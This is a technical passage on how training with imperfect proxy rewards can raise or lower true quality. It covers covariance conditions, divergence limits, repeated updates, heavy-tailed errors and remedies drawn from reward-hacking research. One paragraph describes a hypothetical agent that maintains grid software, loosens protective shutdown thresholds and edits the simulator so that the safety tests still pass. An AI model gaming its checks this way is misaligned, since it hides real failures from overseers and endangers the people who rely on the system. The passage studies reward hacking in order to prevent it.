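Pooling answers from different prompts and computing one covariance can give the wrong sign. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, an easy one and a hard one, and the base policy gives each of two answers half of the time:

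| Prompt | Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | First | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.471 |
| Easy | Second | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.529 |
| Hard | First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Hard | Second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.667 |

The correlation between proxy and true reward across all four answers is 0.96, but on both prompts the proxy gives the worse answer a higher score. The update lowers the average true reward from 0.850 to 0.847 on the easy prompt and from 0.150 to 0.133 on the hard one, so the overall average falls from 0.500 to 0.490.

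The pooled covariance is 0.12. The difference between the prompts contributes 0.1225, since both rewards are high on the easy prompt and low on the hard one. Differences between answers to the same prompt contribute the remaining −0.0025. Training can act only on this second part, because the policy determines the answers but not the prompts.

A reward model can thus score well in an evaluation that pools prompts just by recognising which questions are easy. To find out whether an update will help, a developer needs to score at least two answers per prompt and compare each answer's scores with the averages for its own prompt. Small correlations take many judgements to detect. For example, a within-prompt correlation of 0.1 is about two standard errors from zero when the number of judged answers exceeds the number of prompts by roughly 400.

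When the covariance is positive on some prompts and negative on others, the overall change depends on each prompt's covariance divided by its average weight. The two prompts above have the same covariance, but the hard one loses nearly six times as much because its low average weight makes the same 0.1 gap between proxy scores a much larger relative difference. A developer who checks the proxy mainly on prompts the model already handles well may miss most of the damage.

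### Discrimination and alignment

A positive covariance gives the direction of the change. To explain its size, Russo compares training on a proxy with training on the true reward itself. The *coefficient of variation* (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Writing the covariance as the correlation times the two standard deviations gives

$$\frac{\text{true gain when training on the proxy}}{\text{true gain when training on the true reward}}=\frac{\mathrm{CV}_0(w)}{\mathrm{CV}_0(r^*)}\times\mathrm{Corr}_0(w,r^*)$$

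The first factor on the right measures how sharply the proxy distinguishes between answers, compared with the true reward. Russo calls the second factor *alignment*. The proposition concerns pass/fail criteria and a single decision within a longer task, where the gain is the immediate advantage of changing that decision. When a complete answer counts as one decision, this immediate advantage is the whole gain.

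Applied to answers A, B and C, the formula shows how a filter can do better than the true reward:

| Weight | Relative discrimination | Alignment | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.033 |
| Proxy reward | 0.61 | 0.88 | +0.018 |
| 1 if proxy exceeds 0.50, otherwise 0 | 4.66 | 0.90 | +0.137 |
| 1 if proxy exceeds 0.63, otherwise 0 | 33.3 | −0.31 | −0.343 |

Training on the raw proxy gives about half the gain of training on the true reward. Filtering at 0.50 removes B and gives four times the gain of training on the true reward. The true rewards of A and B differ by only 0.3 around an average of 0.743, so weighting by them changes the policy only slightly. Raising the cutoff to 0.63 leaves only C. Discrimination is then very high, but the correlation has turned negative, so the high discrimination makes the loss larger.

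Russo's example has 100 options, which the base policy chooses equally often. Ninety-nine of them give rewards between 0 and 1 that average 0.5 and are mostly near 0 or 1. The remaining option reliably gives about 0.9. Russo compares two ways of turning these rewards into passes and failures. The first, which Russo calls "faithful", is the random filter that gives the same expected update as raw-reward weighting. The second passes every attempt whose reward is above a fixed cutoff.

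Suppose all the ordinary options have the same payment distribution, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, which is in the middle of Russo's range. Faithful weighting raises the special option's share from 1 to 1.8 percent and the average payment by 0.003. With a cutoff of 0.8, the special option passes 92 percent of the time and the others 30 percent, so its share reaches 3 percent and the average payment rises by 0.008. At a cutoff of about 0.97, all the options pass 11 percent of the time and the gain disappears. At 0.99, the special option passes 1.5 percent of the time and the others 6.4 percent, so its share falls to 0.2 percent and the average payment falls by 0.003.

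Very high cutoffs select options for their volatility. The loss is small here because the ordinary options all average 0.5, so even a policy that never chose the special option would lose only 0.004. If the most volatile options also had low averages, the same cutoff could cause a much larger loss.

Russo also proves that the squared coefficient of variation of the weight equals the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the base policy. The gain in true reward can therefore be written as

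$$\Delta J_*=\mathrm{Corr}_0(w,r^*)\times\sigma_*\times\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $\sigma_*$ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. No policy at that chi-squared distance can gain more than $\sigma_*\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so alignment is the share of this maximum that the update achieves.

Russo recommends the chi-squared divergence as a diagnostic, since a developer can calculate it from the two models without new samples or labels. If the divergence is small, training has achieved little. A large divergence implies a large improvement in the reward used as the training weight, but when that reward is a proxy, the true reward may have fallen. Among the four rules above, the filter at 0.63 produces by far the largest divergence, 49, and is the only one that lowers the true reward.

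### Conditions that guarantee a gain

Estimating the covariance requires true rewards for some of the answers. If nobody can supply them, a developer may still be able to use what they know about the proxy to argue that the covariance is positive. Each condition below concerns a single prompt and the base policy's answers to it.

Suppose first that every answer has a fixed true reward and that the weight is an increasing function of it. Draw two answers independently from the base policy, and mark the second one's values with a prime. Then

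$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(w,r^*)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w-w')(r^*-r^{*\prime})\big]\ge 0$$

because the answer with the higher true reward also has the higher weight, which makes the product non-negative. The inequality is strict unless all the base policy's answers are equally good. The function can be any increasing one and can differ between prompts, so a grader may be harsh on one question and lenient on another without causing harm.

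*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves a stronger result for exponential weights, assuming the reward equals the probability that an answer is acceptable. The update can't lower the share of answers at or above any given quality level. It therefore can't worsen performance on any deployment goal that rises with quality, even one that gives extra credit for excellent answers or penalises very poor ones. The pairing argument gives the same result for raw-reward weights if $r^*$ is replaced with an indicator for reaching the given quality level.

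Random outcomes break this condition. Suppose an agent chooses each of two plans half the time. The safe plan always earns 0.6. The risky plan earns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.3. A filter that keeps attempts scoring above 0.9 is an increasing function of the outcome, but it keeps only successful attempts at the risky plan. After the update, the agent always takes the risky plan, and its average reward falls from 0.45 to 0.30.

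The filter selects lucky outcomes, but the model can imitate only the choice of plan that preceded them. The update's effect depends on the average weight each plan receives, which depends on the whole distribution of that plan's outcomes. With a linear weighting, the average weight depends only on the average outcome, which is why Russo's faithful reward preserves the objective. The outcome isn't random when a program compares a complete answer with a fixed key. It is random when an agent uses unreliable tools, when a program sometimes fails a test because of timing, or when the score depends on how a user responds.

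A weaker condition allows the proxy to misjudge individual answers. Group the answers by proxy score, and let $m(s)$ be the average true reward of those with score $s$. If $m$ never decreases as the score rises, no non-decreasing weight can lower the true reward. The proof is one line:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(w(s),r^*\big)=\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(w(s),m(s)\big)\ge 0$$

The equality comes from averaging over answers with the same score, and the inequality follows from the same pairing argument as before. A developer can check this condition by plotting average human judgement against proxy score, either separately for each prompt or after removing differences between prompts.

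This condition is still stricter than necessary. Any non-decreasing weight is a combination of cutoffs with positive coefficients. So all such weights are safe for one update exactly when the answers above each cutoff, if there are any, have an average true reward at least as high as the base policy's. In the three-answer example, this fails at a cutoff of 0.63, where only C remains. Raw-reward weights still help in that example because they give that cutoff a small coefficient.

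The size of the proxy's errors provides another condition. Let $e=w-r^*$ be the error when the proxy reward is the weight, and let $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviations of the error and the proxy. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_0(w,r^*)=\mathrm{Var}_0(w)-\mathrm{Cov}_0(w,e)\ge\sigma_w(\sigma_w-\sigma_e)$$

since a covariance is never larger than the product of the standard deviations. The update therefore raises the true reward whenever the errors vary less than the proxy scores do. A constant error is harmless here because it has no spread.

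The errors have to be compared with the proxy's spread within a prompt. For the easy and hard prompts above, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is much less than the proxy's pooled standard deviation of 0.35 but twice its standard deviation of 0.05 within each prompt. An average error that seems small can therefore be too large if the base policy's answers to a given prompt are similar in quality.

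Answers A, B and C also fail this test, with an error spread of 0.100 against a proxy spread of 0.070, even though the update helps. They fail because the two rewards are on different scales. The true rewards of A and B differ by 0.30, but their proxy rewards differ by only 0.14. Multiplying the true reward by a positive constant changes the size of its gain but not the direction, so the developer may rescale it before calculating the errors. Halving the true reward reduces the error spread to 0.037, and the answers then pass. Some rescaling will work whenever the covariance is positive.

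Systematic errors are more dangerous than unrelated ones. Gans models a misspecified reward as $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is a spurious feature that the reward model also favours, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. An example of $s$ would be a confident tone. With this reward as a raw weight,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_0(w,q)=\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_0(q)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(q,s)$$

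If tone is unrelated to quality, the second term is zero and the update helps for any positive $\alpha$. If worse answers tend to sound more confident, the second term is negative. For example, if quality and tone have the same spread and a correlation of −0.5, the update helps only when $\alpha$ is greater than one third.

For exponential weights, Gans shows that the update multiplies the probability of answers of quality $q$, before renormalising, by $e^{\alpha q/\beta}$ times the average of $e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta}$ among base-policy answers of that quality, where $s$ is the spurious feature. When $s$ is independent of quality, this average is the same at every quality level and cancels on renormalising. The effect on quality is then the same as training on $q$ itself at the higher temperature $\beta/\alpha$, so the spurious feature only slows the improvement. When low-quality answers have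 more of the feature, the average is larger for them and can outweigh the effect of $e^{\alpha q/\beta}$. Gans adds that the relation between the feature and quality may differ between the preference data and deployment, in which case a reward model that looked accurate on its training data gives little reassurance.

### When the fit misses the exact update

All these conditions assume that training reaches the exact update. A real network ends at some other policy, where the weight's covariance with the true reward no longer determines whether the true reward rises. For example, the covariance was positive with the checker that never accepted a wrong answer, but an imperfect fit still lowered the share of right answers.

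Russo's bound of $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess loss over the exact update on successful answers, extends to the true reward. The proof limits the difference in probability that the two policies can give to any set of answers. It therefore covers any reward between 0 and 1, including one that training never used. For a single prompt,

$$J_*(\hat\pi)\ge J_*(\pi_0)+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(w,r^*)}{\mathbb{E}_0[w]}-\sqrt{\Delta/2}$$

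where $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy. A gain is certain if the exact update's gain exceeds the last term. For A, B and C, the exact gain of 0.018 requires an excess loss below about 0.0006 for the whole answer. In the checker example the excess loss is 1.2, so the formula guarantees only that at least 22 percent of the answers will be right.

The bound needs a correction when success rates differ between prompts. Easy prompts dominate the training loss, so the average loss can be low even when the fit on hard prompts is poor. Russo's general formula is $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $M$ accounts for such mismatches. Russo sets $M=1$ for text generation, which is correct for one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the same proof requires $M$ to be the average success rate divided by the lowest one. If these are 0.5 and 0.05, $M$ is 10 and the possible shortfall is about three times as large as with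 $M=1$. Measuring the loss with equal weight on every prompt restores $M=1$.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't mention the exact update at all. It applies to any policy that gives only answers the base policy can give, whatever method produced it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, which must be positive, and let $w$ be the proxy reward. Then

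$$\frac{J_*(\pi)-J_*(\pi_0)}{\sigma_*}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_w(\pi)-J_w(\pi_0)}{\sigma_w}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from the base policy. The bound certifies a gain when the proxy's improvement, measured in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the proxy must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

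The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and splits the proxy into $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the policy a chi-squared distance $\chi^2$ from the base policy changes the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times its standard deviation under the base policy. The remainder can therefore contribute at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to the proxy's improvement, and any improvement beyond that must come from the true reward.

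For answers A, B and C, the correlation is 0.88. The following table compares the exact update with two imperfect fits:

| New probabilities (A, B, C) | Proxy reward | $\chi^2$ | Lower bound on true change | Actual true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.551, 0.426, 0.023 (exact) | 0.561 | 0.016 | +0.012 | +0.018 |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.565 | 0.069 | +0.011 | +0.012 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.566 | 0.337 | −0.014 | −0.013 |

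The two imperfect fits have almost the same proxy reward, but one raises the true reward and the other lowers it. The chi-squared divergence distinguishes them because the second fit increases the probability of the rare answer C fivefold. The bound guarantees the gain in the first case, but Russo's bound cannot, because with an excess loss of 0.010 it allows a shortfall of up to 0.07 from the exact update.

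Laidlaw and colleagues show that a worse proxy doesn't guarantee a larger gain, despite the factor $1/\rho$. The right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2})/\rho$, which is close to $\rho/2$ when the correlation is low. On a single prompt, the exact update with raw-reward weights reaches this maximum because its proxy improvement in standard deviations is exactly $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain for that update whenever the correlation is positive, which agrees with the covariance identity, but at low correlations the guaranteed gain is only about half the actual gain.

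For other policies, the test uses $\kappa$, the proxy's improvement in standard deviations divided by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This is the correlation between the proxy reward and the ratio of new to old probabilities, so it equals 1 if the policy has moved only in the direction of the proxy and is lower if it also changed in other ways. If $\kappa$ is positive, the theorem guarantees a gain when $\kappa^2+\rho^2>1$. A weak proxy therefore requires training that changes little except what the proxy rewards. With a proxy correlation of $\rho=0.9$, $\kappa$ must be above 0.44, while with $\rho=0.5$ it must be above 0.87.

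The theorem's correlation pools all prompts, but this doesn't lead to the error described earlier. The theorem doesn't guarantee a gain for the easy and hard prompts, because $\kappa$ is only 0.12 there and a pooled correlation of 0.96 requires at least 0.28. Pooling makes the test stricter than necessary, because differences between prompts increase the proxy's standard deviation even though the policy can't exploit them. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases, for every correlation between 0 and 1, in which some policy improves both rewards but their bound never guarantees a gain. In these cases the policy has a real choice on only one prompt, where the two rewards agree. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards before applying the theorem removes this extra strictness. The gains stay the same, because training doesn't change how often each prompt occurs.

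Long answers are a bigger obstacle. Suppose training slightly changes the probabilities of all 500 tokens in an answer, independently, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at each token. One plus the divergence multiplies across tokens, so the divergence for the whole answer is $1.01^{500}-1$, or about 144. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by more than seven standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee a gain. Most of those changes may be harmless variations in wording, but they all increase the divergence.

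## Repeated updates and sharper weights

The covariance identity describes one update from the base policy. If a developer samples new answers from the updated policy and trains again, the identity still applies, but the covariance is now over the new policy's answers. Each answer's scores are the same, but the answers' frequencies have changed, which can change the covariance. So a real improvement in the first round doesn't show that a second round will help. A single update with very uneven weights can do the same damage as many updates with more even weights.

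### What repetition does to the policy

If the weights stay fixed, the policy after $k$ exact updates is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)^k}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,w(x,y')^k}$$

and the next round changes the true reward by $\mathrm{Cov}_k(w,r^*)/\mathbb{E}_k[w]$, where the subscript means an average over the answers of $\pi_k$.

This example reuses answers A, B and C, with true rewards of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 and proxy rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rewards are hypothetical, and the figures below are calculated from the formula, not measured.

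| Exact rounds | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 0.551 | 0.426 | 0.023 | 0.561 | 0.761 |
| 5 | 0.754 | 0.210 | 0.036 | 0.591 | 0.819 |
| 16 | 0.922 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 0.619 | 0.864 |
| 40 | 0.873 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.623 | 0.837 |
| 77 | 0.680 | 0.000 | 0.320 | 0.626 | 0.740 |
| 150 | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.827 | 0.637 | 0.487 |
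| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

In the early rounds, probability moves mostly from B to A, a pair the proxy ranks correctly. By round 16, B has almost disappeared, and nearly all the remaining variation is between A and C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The true reward peaks at 0.864 in round 16, drops below its starting value at round 77 and tends to 0.4, while the proxy reward rises in every round. Although the scores stay fixed, the correlation between the two rewards falls from 0.88 under the base policy to about zero at round 16 and −0.99 at round 40.

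The odds of C against A grow by a factor of 0.64/0.62, or about 3 percent, per round, so C overtakes A after 101 rounds. If C had started at one in a million, it would have taken 413 rounds. Making the bad answer 20,000 times rarer therefore delays it only about fourfold, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the odds. The gap in scores matters more. A version of C that scored 1.0 would overtake A in seven rounds. (In a real run, the samples would probably miss a one-in-a-million answer altogether.)

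Filtering uses weights of 0 and 1, so $w^k=w$, and a second exact round with the same cutoff and scores changes nothing. Further rounds matter only if the first fit was imperfect or the developer raises the cutoff. A rule such as "keep the best tenth of the samples" raises it automatically. With continuous scores, two exact rounds of this rule keep the top 1 percent of the base policy's answers, and six rounds keep the top one in a million. This rule can reach the extreme of the proxy's ranking in far fewer rounds than raw-reward weighting.

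### One sharp update instead of many rounds

With exponential weights, $k$ rounds at temperature $\beta$ produce the same policy as one round at temperature $\beta/k$, because the exponents add, so lowering the temperature is equivalent to training for more rounds. Weighting by the raw reward $w$ for $k$ rounds gives a total weight of $w^k=\exp(k\log w)$, which produces the same policy as one exponential update on $\log w$ at temperature $1/k$.

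For A, B and C, one exponential update at a temperature of 0.01 raises the true reward from 0.743 to 0.784. A second update at 0.01 lowers it to 0.555, the same result as a single update at 0.005. The best temperature for a single update is about 0.035, which gives 0.862, and any temperature below about 0.008 leaves the policy worse than it began. These temperatures look small only because the proxy scores of A and C differ by 0.02.

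Gans recommends a higher temperature as the cautious choice when the reward may be wrong. Gans also gives a reason for caution even when the reward was right during training. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of several criteria, such as helpfulness and safety, and the right weights later change. At a low enough temperature, the trained policy almost always gives the answer that was best under the old weights. A developer who had kept the original model and selected among its answers could switch to the new weights, and would do strictly better whenever the best answer is different under them. This comparison assumes the developer can find the best available answer each time, which may take many samples.

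### The top of the proxy's ranking

After enough rounds, the true quality of the highest-scoring available answers determines the result, whatever the proxy's accuracy elsewhere.

If C's proxy reward were 0.60 instead of 0.64, the proxy would still wrongly rank C above B, but it would rank A first. The true reward would rise in every round and approach 0.9. Changing the score of one rare answer by 0.04 moves the limit from 0.4 to 0.9 but hardly affects the first round.

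An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* for methods that select among sampled answers, such as best-of-n. For repeated exact updates, how the true reward changes depends on the earlier curve $m(s)$, the average true reward at proxy score $s$. If $m$ rises and then falls, the true reward can change direction at most once during training, from rising to falling. Depending on where the base policy starts, it may only rise or only fall. If $m$ never falls, the earlier guarantee holds in every round.

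The true reward can also fall first and rise later. The earlier robust and brittle programs have proxy rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 and true rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the base policy writes each of them 49.5 percent of the time and, in the remaining 1 percent of cases, writes a perfect program that scores 1 on both measures. The true reward falls from 0.505 to 0.380 over the first four rounds as the brittle program displaces the robust one. Then the perfect program displaces the brittle one, and by round seven the true reward is 0.544 and rising toward 1. A developer who stopped at the first sign of decline would be left with a worse model than the original.

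This makes it hard to predict the outcome of many rounds by evaluating the base policy. In the three-answer example, about two of every 100 answers sampled from the base policy would be C. With a sample of 100, the estimate of where training ends up would depend almost entirely on the judgements of those two answers.

### Heavy-tailed errors

When scores have no upper limit, the size of the largest errors also matters. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. Incomes are an example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

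If the proxy is the true reward plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, an exponential update at temperature $\beta$ raises the average of each by $1/\beta$. At any temperature, half the rise in the average proxy comes from higher true reward, and the average true reward keeps growing as the developer lowers the temperature.

With a heavy-tailed error, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is infinite at every temperature, so the exponential update doesn't exist. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, with no more true reward than the base policy.

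An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance that the proxy exceeds a large value $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and the true reward always lies between 0 and 1. A new policy behaves like the base policy 99.9 percent of the time and otherwise gives an answer that scores above one million on the proxy. Such answers have probability $10^{-18}$ under the base policy. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 1,000, but the true reward changes by at most 0.001, because only one answer in a thousand is different. The KL divergence is only about 0.03, because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the new policy's answers. The ratio for the high-scoring answers is $10^{15}$, but its logarithm is only about 35, and these answers make up one in a thousand.

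If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the trick would fail. An answer scoring above one million would have a base probability of $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Giving it one time in a thousand would produce a KL divergence of about 1,000, as large as the increase in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues show more generally that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, loosening the KL penalty increases the true reward. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so their theorem about heavy-tailed error describes a possible failure more than an observed one.

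Light tails are not enough for safety, however. Test results and graders' probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed. The errors in the three-answer example aren't heavy-tailed either, but the true reward still falls to 0.4 because the error depends on the answer's quality, and the worst answer has the most inflated score.

### KL and chi-squared limits

The heavy-tailed construction relies on giving a very rare answer far more probability than it had, which a chi-squared limit restricts more tightly than a KL limit. If an answer's probability goes from $\delta$ to $p$, that answer contributes $(p-\delta)^2/\delta$ to the chi-squared divergence and $p\log(p/\delta)$ to the KL divergence. Russo derives the two scaling laws for rare answers from these terms. The next table applies them with a limit of 0.1 on each measure:

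| Base probability | Maximum under a KL limit | Maximum under a chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 10.9 percent | 6.4 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 3.7 percent | 1.1 percent |
| One in a million | 1.2 percent | 0.03 percent |

The KL and chi-squared limits are fairly similar for an answer like C, but for a one-in-a-million hack the KL limit allows almost 40 times as much probability as the chi-squared limit. In the heavy-tailed construction, the chi-squared divergence is about $10^{12}$. If the proxy's variance is finite, the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that its expected value can't grow without bound under a chi-squared limit.

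The chi-squared divergence can stay small even when the new policy drops answers. In the three-answer example, it is 1.04 if all the probability moves to A and 49 if it all moves to C. The corresponding KL divergences are 0.71 and 3.9. Russo contrasts both measures with the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over the old policy's answers and is used in the reinforcement-learning algorithm TRPO. A limit on the reverse KL divergence rules out dropping any answer completely, so a policy that always gives A would never satisfy it.

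This asymmetry also makes a chi-squared limit easier to set. Suppose that a developer maximises the proxy reward of A, B and C under one limit or the other:

| | KL limit | Chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best true reward at any limit | 0.862 | 0.878 |
| Limit that gives it | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Limit beyond which training does harm | 1.10 | 4.9 |

The developer could set the chi-squared limit five times too loose before the policy became worse than the base policy. The margin for the KL limit is less than a factor of two. However, the 500-token example suggests that a developer may not be able to use the chi-squared limit in this form for long answers.

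The limit must also be measured from the original policy. Russo's main theorem is that the exact update for pass/fail rewards already maximises the first-order estimate of improvement among all policies within a certain chi-squared distance of the latest policy, where the data determine that distance. This makes each round conservative, but it doesn't limit the total distance from the original policy. In the three-answer example, no round after the fortieth moves the policy by more than 0.0003, yet by round 150 the chi-squared divergence from the original policy is 33. The method would look nearly converged to a developer who monitors only the change per round.

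### Strong optimisation of a fixed objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the bad limit in examples like this one is typical when an agent is capable enough. In their model, a designer specifies a proxy reward once. The agent then learns how its environment works and follows the plan that earns the most proxy reward. The rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

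Marklund and colleagues illustrate the argument with an agent that maintains software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would be safe here, because nobody would accept its changes to the code. The designer could forbid these two tricks, but they argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

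They define a catastrophe by comparing two baselines. The first is the best expected performance of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes, which is useless but harmless. The second is the performance of a capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to those wishes. They assume that the second is much worse, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. Their first theorem states that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to carry at least

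$$\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. $\mathrm{Bern}(\cdot)$ denotes a yes/no distribution with the given probability of yes, and $v$ is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of its true reward.

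The factor $1/p$ is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Correctly identifying one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to rank safe outcomes first in a very large number of possible situations.

The size of the bound depends on $V^\dagger$, $v$ and $p$. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $v=0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, it is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme values in mind. They suggest that describing one outcome, such as the complete future record of a software system, could take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish these magnitudes.

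The more questionable assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one lookup table is a bad program would then reveal nothing about any other lookup table, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises from such cases. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. The paper argues that the bound would remain very large and leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The proof also assumes that the true rewards are independent of which outcomes are attainable and that the agent finds the best plan for the proxy.

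Reward-weighted fine-tuning approaches that last condition only in the limit of many rounds or very low temperatures, and only among answers the base policy gives. For weaker optimisation, Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result that they call "Goldilocks' Law". They consider an agent that maximises $\lambda$ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a harmless starting policy. The solution is the exponential update with temperature $1/\lambda$. If the harmless policies sometimes differ in true quality, then some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ improve on the starting policy, however little information the designer can communicate.

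This is because, for small $\lambda$, the change in true reward is approximately $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(r,r^*)$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $r^*$ is the true reward, so a proxy needs only a positive covariance with the true reward to be useful at first. The theorem states only that a suitable proxy exists. It doesn't show that a developer's actual proxy will work, how large the gain is, or where it ends.

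### Stopping early and collecting new labels

The simplest remedy is to stop while the covariance is still positive. In the three-answer example, a developer could have people judge a sample of the current policy's answers after each round and stop when the covariance within prompts reaches zero. The covariance is too small to measure precisely near the peak, but stopping anywhere from round 10 to round 28 gives a true reward within 0.01 of the best. A bigger difficulty is that the true reward peaks at different times for different prompts, so a single stopping point for the whole model will be too early for some prompts and too late for others.

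Judgements of the current policy's answers can also correct the proxy itself without giving up later gains. C makes up 2 percent of the base policy's answers but 6 percent by round 16, so new labels contain three times as much evidence about C just before it becomes a problem. If relabelling at round 16 lowers C's score to 0.40, each later round reduces C's share relative to A's, and the true reward reaches 0.899 after ten more rounds.

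Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest that continual learning of preferences might reduce risk without limiting what the system can do. Their negative theorems assume a proxy that the designer fixes in advance, so they don't apply to one that changes as the designer sees what the agent does. Whether updating the proxy is enough to prevent catastrophe remains open.

### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

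If new labels are unavailable, a developer can look for a policy that does well under every reward that could be the true one, given what they know. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume the developer knows only the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy. They choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over all rewards with that correlation.

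The worst case has a closed form. Let $P$ be the proxy's improvement in standard deviations. Then

$$\frac{J_*(\pi)-J_*(\pi_0)}{\sigma_*}\;\ge\;\rho P-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}$$

The true reward is the sum of $\rho$ times the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy moves by $P$ in the direction of the proxy and by $\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}$ in other directions. In the worst case, the remainder points exactly opposite to the policy's movement in those other directions.

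This bound guarantees a gain for exactly the same policies as Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, but the guaranteed gain is larger unless it is zero or the correlation is perfect. For a single exact update on one prompt with raw-reward weights, $P^2=\chi^2$, so the last term is zero and the bound equals the actual gain. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem understates that gain by up to half.

For A, B and C, the policy with the best worst case gives A 95.5 percent of the time and C 4.5 percent. Its true reward is 0.878, higher than at any point in the repeated updates, and it can be found without knowing the true reward of any individual answer. The method keeps a little of C because the correlation alone is equally consistent with C being an excellent answer.

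Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including simulated traffic control, a simulated pandemic and language-model training. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded vehicle speed while the true reward depended on commuting time. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, which subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, but were only competitive on the true reward. In the language-model task, the method also beat an ensemble of reward models on worst-case reward. These worst-case results are less impressive because the method optimises worst-case reward directly.

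The method depends on two quantities that are hard to obtain: the ratio of new to old probabilities for each situation and action, and $\rho$. In these experiments, a separate network estimated the ratio. When that network had too little training, policies trained with the older penalty reached situations that the reference policy never visited. A correlation under the reference policy doesn't constrain the true reward in those situations, so the worst case is unlimited. For $\rho$, Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in the traffic task to 0.9 in a blood-glucose task. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $\rho$.

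### Repairing the proxy

The example in which C's score fell from 0.64 to 0.60 suggests a cheaper remedy than learning a new reward. A few corrections may be enough, if they concern the answers that training is moving towards. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this for tasks with many steps. They keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to add to it:

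1. Train a policy on the current corrected proxy.
2. Collect attempts at the task from this policy and from a reference policy, and ask people which attempt in each pair they prefer.
3. Fit the correction to all the preferences so far, then repeat.

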